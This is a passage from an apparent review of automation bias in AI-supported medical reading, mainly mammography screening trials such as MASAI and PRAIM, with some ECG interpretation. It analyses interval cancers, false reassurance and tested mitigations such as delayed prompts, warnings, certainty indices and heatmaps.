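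Physicians' experience gives them good reason to trust a "normal" statement. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm, several of whom considered the current software reliable at recognising normal ECGs. One said, "If it says it's normal, it is likely normal." Another did not look at the computer statements at all. The first physician will be right nearly every time, but could be falsely reassured in the rare case when a "normal" statement is wrong.

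Missed atrial fibrillation causes harm more slowly. In the New York study, the software labelled 10% of abnormal rhythms as normal. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the software had reported a normal rhythm. In another case, a 71-year-old man's ECG at a local health check clearly showed atrial fibrillation, but the software reported a different, less serious disturbance, and he was told to come back in a year. Lindow and colleagues started with patients whom the software had labelled with atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they could not count people like him, who, unlike the 12 Swedish patients, may have needed anticoagulants.

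## AI support in screening trials and national programmes

American clinics adopted CAD widely before large studies of ordinary screening, such as Lehman and colleagues', found no benefit. Pesapane warns that the same could happen with AI, now that the FDA has cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology. Vara, a German software company, says in its announcement *PRAIM* that 40% of Germany's national screening centres already use its AI product. Many Swedish regions have also started using AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

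However, a large randomised trial in Sweden has already counted interval cancers in screening with AI support. CAD had not been tested this way when American clinics adopted it.

### Fewer marks than CAD and a larger role

Newer software finds roughly 90% of cancers, about the same share as ImageChecker did, but flags far fewer women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the Dutch program Transpara on 15,356 women in the German screening programme. It gave its top score to 8% of them, including 102 of the 115 women with cancer (89%). The average radiologist in the study found 77% of the cancers. The 89% and 77% figures are both somewhat too high, because the 115 cancers include only those that a radiologist or the software found.

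With so few false alarms, a radiologist has good reason to take a high score seriously. AI support can add marks, as CAD did, but it can also sort mammograms before anyone reads them, label some of them normal and determine how many radiologists read each one. An error can therefore affect how a mammogram is read before any radiologist sees it.

### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial ran at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, in which only mammograms with the top risk score of 10 went to a second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. Radiologists could see the score throughout.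 For scores of 8 to 10, they read the mammogram first without Transpara's marks and then with them. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They intended a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

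The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancers that Lund University reported after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
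| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers than those without it, so there were only seven more false alarms. In Fenton's first study of computer-aided detection (CAD), there were about 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

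Radiologists often overruled the software's high scores. Lång and colleagues had told them to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the safety analysis, 490 women were in this category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301.

Lång and colleagues concluded that AI did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because the share of healthy women recalled was the same in both groups. But that comparison is evidence only about commission errors. If a radiologist wrongly trusts a low score, the woman is not recalled, and her cancer is found later, as an interval cancer or at another screen.

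### Interval cancers as a test of false reassurance

In the trial, there were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI than without it. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the difference was not statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%.

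The result therefore makes a large increase unlikely, even though about 92% of the women in the AI group had their mammograms read by only one radiologist. Lund University also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes with AI, which is reassuring because these are the most dangerous cancers to miss.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about false reassurance because it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screen, and others might never have caused harm.

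A fall in interval cancers can also hide some harm. Suppose AI helped radiologists find 25 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers, but false reassurance and the loss of a second reader added 14. The total would fall by 11, as it did in the trial.

A rough calculation suggests how large the hidden harm could be. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, radiologists could not see the AI's scores during the first readings, and 13 (12%) of the 105 cancers that two radiologists found this way had not received the top score. The share was 13% among cancers found at screening in the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI. At that rate, about 33 of the 262 cancers found by double reading in MASAI would have scored below the top score of 10.

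In the English experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers recalled 45% fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. A loss that large in MASAI would mean about 15 missed cancers, not all of which would be found before the next screen. The trial could easily have had such a loss without showing a rise in interval cancers.

The safety analysis is a more direct check and shows no sign of such a loss. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 36 cancers with scores below 10. Judging by the German and Norwegian figures, double reading found about 25 such cancers in the control group. If radiologists with AI had missed 45% of the cancers that double reading would have found, they would have found about 14.

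That comparison relies on figures from other countries, and 30 of the 36 cancers had scores of 8 or 9, for which the software could also show marks. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the group most at risk from false reassurance. Based on the German figures, double reading would have found about eight, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases.

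The researchers could test this properly by scoring the control group's mammograms with the AI software and comparing how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found with and without AI. They did not run the software on these mammograms during the trial, but they planned to store all the trial's mammograms for later analysis.

### When radiologists chose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose Vara's AI viewer or their usual software for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer for the report.

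The viewer labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. It also had a "safety net" for the examinations it classified as highly suspicious, about 1.5% of the total. A radiologist first read these mammograms without a warning. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

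After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose a viewer. Some read the labelled examinations quickly in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had better tools for difficult cases and made it easier to discuss them with colleagues who did not use the AI viewer. As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group had the "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Hardly any women with the label had cancer, so the control group had a higher proportion of cancers, which made AI look less useful than it was.

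Eisemann and colleagues could correct for this because the software had scored every woman, including those whose radiologists did not use it. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given its label and the radiologists involved. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and little weight to those of radiologists who almost always or almost never used it. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, the apparent effect was only 0.8%.

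Cancer detection was also higher with AI before adjustment. Among examinations without the "normal" label, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without it. The result for recalls depends much more on the adjustment, since the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

The main analysis also adjusted only for whether an examination had the "normal" label, not for how suspicious the others were. Among examinations without that label, the software rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have contained slightly more cancers, unless differences between radiologists or sites explain the gap.

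Some of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were DCIS, as with CAD. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. Radiologists with AI also found fewer invasive cancers of the highest grade (0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8). That could be due to chance, given the many comparisons, but it needs checking against interval cancers, which PRAIM has not yet reported. The MASAI results were more favourable, because radiologists there found significantly more invasive cancers (270 compared with 217) as well as more DCIS.

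### Cancers labelled normal and alerts that readers overruled

PRAIM is unusual in reporting what happened when the AI labelled a woman with cancer normal. Eisemann and colleagues point out that radiologists using AI still found 20 cancers among the examinations it had labelled normal, but radiologists not using AI found 25 among far fewer women.

| Examinations labelled normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
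|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists using AI would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20 if they had matched the control group's detection rate. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and would be expected if the label had falsely reassured some radiologists.

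The recall figures are evidence against that explanation. If the "normal" label had reassured radiologists, those using AI should have recalled fewer of the women who had it, but they recalled slightly more. The shortfall appeared only after recall, when fewer of the recalled women had a biopsy. The label might have influenced the decision to biopsy too, but the figures are not adjusted for differences between radiologists and sites. Radiologists who noticed something suspicious may also have switched to their usual software before reporting it, which would have moved some cancers into the control group.

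Even if the "normal" label did cause all 16 of the missing cancers, the programme would still have gained overall, because radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

PRAIM's double reading may also have limited the harm. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other gave an opinion without it. In MASAI, if a woman had a score of 9 or lower, usually only one radiologist read her mammogram, and that radiologist had seen the score.

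PRAIM's radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw and accepted the other 1,077. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas at best about one ImageChecker prompt in 170 would be on a cancer, so radiologists had much better reason to look carefully at PRAIM's alerts.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose warnings radiologists dismissed had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out using two to three years of follow-up. If one in 20 had cancer, the radiologists dismissed about 58 correct warnings. In the Strasbourg experiment, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers dismissed 13 correct marks placed by the AI and none placed by a colleague.

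### Why few trials report the AI's errors separately

Researchers need an AI score for every woman in both groups to compare how radiologists handle the AI's errors with and without its help. PRAIM had these scores, but in MASAI the AI did not score the control group.

Such trials also need many women. If radiologists normally find five cancers per 1,000 women, and about one in eight of those has a score below 10, they find only about six such cancers per 10,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in that number, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI.

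Follow-up is also difficult because a cancer that both the radiologist and the software miss becomes known only when it causes symptoms or appears at a later screen, and by then many interval cancers are hard to classify. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that eight had been clearly missed, 19 had not been visible, and the rest had shown only minimal signs. A low AI score could not have led a radiologist to overlook a cancer that was not visible.

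The software often gives no useful warning about interval cancers. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI gave a low score to eight of 18 interval cancers and marked only the wrong place in seven others. Half of the 18 were found on extra MRI scans, so some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

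Newer software may not solve this. In the Norwegian study of Transpara, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update therefore mainly improved the scores of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

Some researchers avoid automation bias by hiding the AI's output during the first reading, as Lehnen and colleagues did. In their study, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a top AI score was enough to send it to a group discussion. The software flagged ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but recalls rose from 689 to 838.

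Such a design cannot measure how a low score affects a radiologist, but it does show which cancers a radiologist who deferred to the software could miss. The average radiologist found only eight or nine of the 13 cancers that the software missed, so a programme with a single reader would miss about a third of them even without automation bias. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an often aggressive type that lacks the three main drug targets. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type. If radiologists had deferred to the low scores, the missed cancers could have been more dangerous than the extra ones found.

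### General radiologists with AI

In July 2026 *Radiology* published a study of American radiologists by Matthew McCabe and colleagues. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the AI software used in the study. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 3.76. Breast imaging specialists found 4.76 with AI, not significantly different from their rate before. General radiologists read about 70% of American screening mammograms, so the improvement could matter to many women.

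*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a conference abstract covering 577,742 mammograms, is one of the few direct comparisons of AI support and CAD in practice. The radiologists used older CAD tools in the earlier period and AI support in the later one. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4% after the change, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. That is more than in MASAI but far fewer than in Fenton's first study of CAD.

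The improvement cannot all be credited to the software. If a radiologist did not recall a woman whose mammogram the AI had marked as suspicious, a breast imaging expert could review the case, so some women had a second human reader, which is unusual in the United States. McCabe and colleagues also compared different periods, September 2021 to May 2022 without the AI and August to December 2022 with it. As Nishikawa pointed out about CAD, software that finds cancers earlier raises the detection rate most in its first year, and the AI period lasted only five months.

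The English eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, which *Radiology* published a week earlier, reported sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed, whereas McCabe and colleagues averaged over all women. The same radiologists could therefore show both results, although Pesapane says that the two studies point in opposite directions. McCabe and colleagues had no data on interval or missed cancers, so their study cannot show whether general radiologists did worse when the AI was wrong.

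### Programmes that leave low-risk mammograms unread

In a Spanish trial published in March 2026, software excluded the two-thirds of mammograms it classified as low risk, and radiologists read only the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls rose by nearly as much.

If radiologists don't read the mammograms that the software scores as low risk, it can't falsely reassure them about those mammograms, but the programme misses any cancers they contain. Radiologists would probably have found few cancers in them. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, another Norwegian study, only 1.8% of screen-detected cancers were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the gain in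 cancer detection in PRAIM would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7% if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal.

In PRAIM, German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had labelled "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a "normal" label nor an alert. This does not prove that the label made radiologists less careful, because easy cases take less time anyway and PRAIM could not measure reading times without AI.

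Results from Denmark are also good on average. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a non-randomised comparison in which detection in the national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. More randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. If researchers in these trials also use AI to score the control groups' mammograms, pooling the results could provide enough cancers with low AI scores to measure how often AI falsely reassures radiologists.

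## Tests of ways to reduce the harm

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw some of the software's marks only after a first look at the mammogram. Neither study tested whether looking first reduces automation bias, and the most direct test of that used students.

### Reading first and seeing the prompts afterwards

A prompt shown from the start draws the reader's eye and may cut short the search of the rest of the image. If the prompt appears only after the reader has decided, it can't distort the first search.

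Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared two ways of showing computer prompts. The study took place at the University of Warwick with 20 people who had no training in reading mammograms. Kunar pasted tumours from four cancer cases onto normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognise them. In one session, they judged 1,000 mammograms with the prompts visible from the start. In the other, they judged each mammogram without prompts, then saw it again with any prompts and could change their answer.

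One mammogram in ten showed a cancer. The simulated CAD correctly prompted 60% of the cancers, put the prompt in the wrong place for 20% and gave no prompt for the other 20%. It also prompted a quarter of the normal mammograms.

Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they read the mammograms before seeing the prompts and 29% when the prompts were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cancers with a prompt in the wrong place. The order made no significant difference for cancers without a prompt.

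However, participants missed more of the correctly prompted cancers when they read the mammograms first (11%) than when they saw the prompts immediately (6%). Kunar suggests that people who had already given an answer were more inclined to dismiss a prompt that contradicted it.

The loss from reading first matters more with better software. Participants who read first lost 5 points on correctly prompted cancers and gained an average of about 15 to 28 points on the others, depending on how the overall miss rates weight the three kinds of cancer. The gain and loss would cancel out if the software correctly prompted between 74% and 85% of cancers. If it correctly prompted 90%, reading first would have made these participants miss slightly more cancers.

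The gain is hard to interpret, because participants said only whether there was a cancer, not where it was. A prompt in the wrong place could still have led them to the correct answer. Their second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they can hardly have searched the image again. Kunar thinks they probably took the prompt as a sign that they had missed something. But if they had simply trusted prompts more, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal mammograms with prompts, and those false alarms did not rise significantly.

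The experiment had no session without CAD, so it can't show whether reading the image before seeing the CAD results removes the harm or only reduces it. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on their first pass when they knew CAD would follow.

Kunar argues that experts and novices search images in basically the same way, which is a reason to expect similar effects in radiologists. But radiologists know far more about what cancer looks like and spend much longer on each mammogram, so the effect is probably not the same size for them. The Milan experiment is less encouraging, because radiologists followed about a third of the AI's wrong suggestions whether or not they read the images before seeing its advice.

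### Showing the computer's findings only on request

In Kunar's other experiment, 20 participants gave a first answer and could then choose whether to see the prompts. They asked for the prompts on 34% of the mammograms. Overall, they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

Participants probably raised fewer false alarms because they seldom saw a false prompt. When they asked for help and got a false prompt, they raised more false alarms than in the automatic session. They asked for help about equally often whether or not there was a cancer, so they don't seem to have saved the software for the mammograms where it could help most. Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second, so some participants may not have been trying very hard.

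Dutch researchers designed a different way for readers to request the software's advice. In the experiment reported in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers clicked on a spot that worried them. If the software had found something there, it outlined the area and showed how suspicious it was on a colour scale from yellow to red. It showed nothing about the rest of the image. The researchers wanted to help readers judge what they had already noticed, which ordinary prompts do poorly.

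Four screening radiologists and five other readers with mammography skills read 120 cases with and without this tool. Forty of the cases showed cancers that the original screening had missed. The researchers measured sensitivity at thresholds where readers would wrongly recall fewer than 10% of healthy women. Average sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with the tool, but most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the tool.

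The radiologists took only 2.8 seconds longer per case with the tool, an average of 72.8 seconds compared with 70.0 without it. The larger drawback was that cancers could be missed when readers did not click on them. The average reader neither opened nor reported five of the software's 41 correct marks. Ordinary prompts would at least have pointed these out.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared the tool with ordinary prompts in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms both ways. Their score for locating cancers at low false-alarm rates was 0.57 unaided, did not change with ordinary prompts, and was 0.62 with the tool. As in other sequential studies, the unaided score may be lower than it would have been without CAD, because it came from the first stage of the session with prompts.

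These results are better evidence that showing findings on request helps radiologists than that it prevents automation bias, because neither Dutch experiment has separate published results for the cancers the software missed. A radiologist who clicks on a faint tumour and gets no finding might be even more reassured than one who sees a mammogram without prompts, because the negative result seems specific to that spot.

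### Warning readers that the computer makes mistakes

In 2023, Warwick psychologists published three experiments on warnings, with 40 untrained participants in each. They told half the participants beforehand that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half that it can make people miss them. In the first experiment, this mild warning made no difference to misses or false alarms.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the warning much stronger. They told one group that the prompts were often wrong and that they should ignore them, and told the other group to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a normal mammogram had a prompt. They missed no more of the correctly prompted cancers than the other group, and the warning made no difference to the detection of unprompted cancers.

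Half of the mammograms in that experiment showed cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancer in only one mammogram in ten, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. The second result is more relevant to screening, where cancer is rarer still, and it suggests that warnings reduce commission errors more than omission errors.

The warning may have had even less effect than these results suggest. The comparison group was told to use the prompts, so some of the difference could come from that encouragement. The statistical evidence for the improvements in the second experiment was also weak. Warned participants did not spend longer on each mammogram (1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7), so the results don't support the idea that a warning makes people search more thoroughly.

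Telling radiologists to ignore software installed to help them is also odd, because those who managed it would lose the benefit of correct prompts. The participants couldn't fully ignore the prompts, which continued to influence them in every experiment.

The closest test on clinicians tried to change their attitude to AI. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists in two studies of mammogram reading, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. In one study, they primed the radiologists to feel positive, negative, ambivalent or neutral about AI. The radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions despite the priming.

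### Showing how certain the computer is

A computer diagnosis of "STEMI" looks the same whether the case is clear or marginal. If the program also printed how likely the diagnosis was to be right, doctors could be more sceptical when the likelihood was low. The Brno researchers proposed likelihood scores after finding that fellows read ECGs more accurately with four suggested diagnoses than with none.

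*SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019) tested a certainty index in an online survey of 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. Participants saw 36 ECGs with a short story about a man with chest pain, and judged whether each showed a STEMI. A third of the ECGs did, a third were normal and a third were borderline. Most came with an invented percentage for the computer's certainty that the ECG showed a STEMI.

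The study concludes that the index made participants more accurate (odds ratio 1.063), but its own counts show lower accuracy with the index. Participants gave 1,868 correct answers out of 2,535 with an index (74%) and, by subtraction from the total, 574 out of 727 without one (79%). The results for each level of the index, calculated from the reported odds ratios, also give 74% overall.

| Certainty index for STEMI | Correct answers |
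|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 65% |

Only the drop with a high index was clearly significant. Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low index made people rely less on the computer and study the tracing more carefully, though they did not measure how long anyone looked at it.

Participants could produce the same pattern by simply deferring to the computer. The index gave the computer's certainty that a tracing showed a STEMI, so a low figure meant that a STEMI was unlikely, not that the computer was unsure. Only a third of the tracings showed a STEMI, so a low index would tend to be right and a high one wrong. But participants did not do significantly better when the index was correct than when it was wrong, which counts against this explanation.

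The difference may instead come from the tracings. Judging by the number of answers at each level, every participant probably saw a given ECG with the same index. If so, only eight tracings had no index, and each level had only eight to ten. A few difficult ECGs with a high index could explain the result. A better test would show each tracing with a different index to different people. This experiment gives no good evidence that a certainty index protects readers from wrong advice.

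In the CADET II mammography trial, the software drew larger prompts where it calculated a higher likelihood of cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined how readers responded to prompt size in 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones. Readers were more likely to recall women with larger prompts, both when the prompt marked a cancerous mass and when the woman was healthy. Some of the larger prompts probably marked areas that would have worried readers anyway. But if the size influenced readers, it would have made them more likely to follow the software's false alarms as well as its correct prompts.

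### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation should let the reader check the basis for the computer's advice. For example, if a heatmap shows that a high category depends on harmless overlapping tissue, the reader can reject that category. A heatmap seems less likely to help when the software misses a cancer, since the software may have nothing to highlight.

Heatmaps worked best in the Milan experiment, where radiologists who had them followed wrong suggestions about half as often. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the least experienced pair benefited most, as their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced pair still followed about one wrong suggestion in six.

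Heatmaps may have looked more useful than they are, both because radiologists had gained practice by the last session and because of how the researchers created the errors. The researchers shifted the AI's category by one step but presumably left the heatmap unchanged. A radiologist might then see a suspicious category beside an unremarkable heatmap and notice the conflict. When a real AI makes a mistake, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so they are more likely to agree.

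Other evidence is less favourable. In the other study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists followed incorrect suggestions whether they were given no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* mentions earlier research in which explanations of individual X-rays increased reliance on AI advice even when it was wrong. The Siena ECG readers rated wrong explanations about as highly as correct ones.

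Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, is also cautious about heatmaps, writing in the opinion article on teaching residents that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. Pesapane advises treating it as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

Researchers also sometimes measure whether clinicians like an AI's explanations instead of whether the explanations help them catch its errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British radiologists used a simulated AI to judge how far lung cancers had spread. All three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, and they rated the explanations as useful for confirming or challenging its recommendations. Greater willingness is good if the system is reliable, but it could also lead radiologists to accept its mistakes.

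### Changing the software's threshold

Mammography software scores how suspicious each area is and shows a prompt if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unprompted, so the lack of a prompt can falsely reassure readers in fewer cases. But more healthy women's mammograms get prompts, which take time to dismiss and may lead to unnecessary recalls.

Taib and colleagues recommend taking this into account when calibrating thresholds. They inferred this recommendation from readers' results with the software at one setting and did not test a lower threshold.

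The formula for gain and loss shows what lowering the software's threshold for prompts might achieve. Suppose correct prompts add 4 points to readers' sensitivity and missing ones take away 32, as in the English experiment. If the software prompts 90% of cancers, the net gain is 0.4 points. If a lower threshold raises that to 95%, the net gain is 2.2 points. Among 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer, readers would find about one more cancer with the lower threshold than with the original one.

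Suppose the same change doubles the share of healthy women with prompts from 10% to 20%, or about 1,000 more women. If each of their mammograms takes nine seconds longer to read, the difference Taib and colleagues found between mammograms with no prompts and those with four or more, the programme needs another two and a half hours of reading. That seems like little extra work to find a cancer. Unnecessary recalls could be the bigger drawback, since recalling 2% of those extra women would mean 20 more false alarms.

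The calculation assumes that readers respond to prompts as they did before, which is unlikely. When prompts are more common, each one is weaker evidence of cancer, and readers may start to dismiss correct ones. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that CAD helped radiologists reduce errors, but that they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. The absence of a prompt also becomes stronger evidence that a woman is healthy, so readers may rely on it more. The few cancers still unprompted could then be even easier to miss.

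Showing findings only on request may make a low threshold for marking more tolerable. The Dutch researchers set their software to allow an average of two false marks per image, about four times the usual number for masses. Readers never opened half of these false marks because they were not worried about those areas.

### Training, accountability and records of disagreement

Several other proposals have much less supporting evidence. Kunar recommends teaching mammogram readers, especially newly qualified ones, about cognitive biases and the effects of rare targets. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, also call for training and for standard procedures for reading with AI. Neither tested a course on clinicians.

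Ordinary clinical training may have helped residents in the Ankara experiment resist wrong risk estimates. The advanced residents resisted them much better than the early-stage residents did, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that the advanced group had completed a rotation in breast imaging. But that group also had more general experience and had not been randomly assigned to the rotation. The early-stage residents chose the right category for only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI's estimate was suitable, so they may have needed to learn more about mammograms before a lesson on automation bias could help them.

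The weekly feedback on difficult ECG cases in Toronto is closer to a real test, since doctors called the treatment team much sooner after it began. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and the feedback covered heart attacks that are hard to recognise with or without a computer. Courses and feedback take clinicians' time, but unlike hiding the software's output, they need not reduce the benefit of correct advice.

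Dratsch suggested to RSNA that clinicians who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Mammogram readers are already responsible for their readings, so a screening programme would have to add something, such as regular reviews of missed cancers. That might make readers check the software more carefully, or just recall more women to avoid blame.

Pesapane proposes that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, a department would have a record of where the software tends to fail on the department's patients. This would take little time per case, but a radiologist who sees the AI's output first and adopts its mistake has no disagreement to write down. The record would therefore work best if radiologists noted their own opinion before seeing the output. Even then, the record would not show a cancer that both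 missed until someone compared it with later diagnoses.
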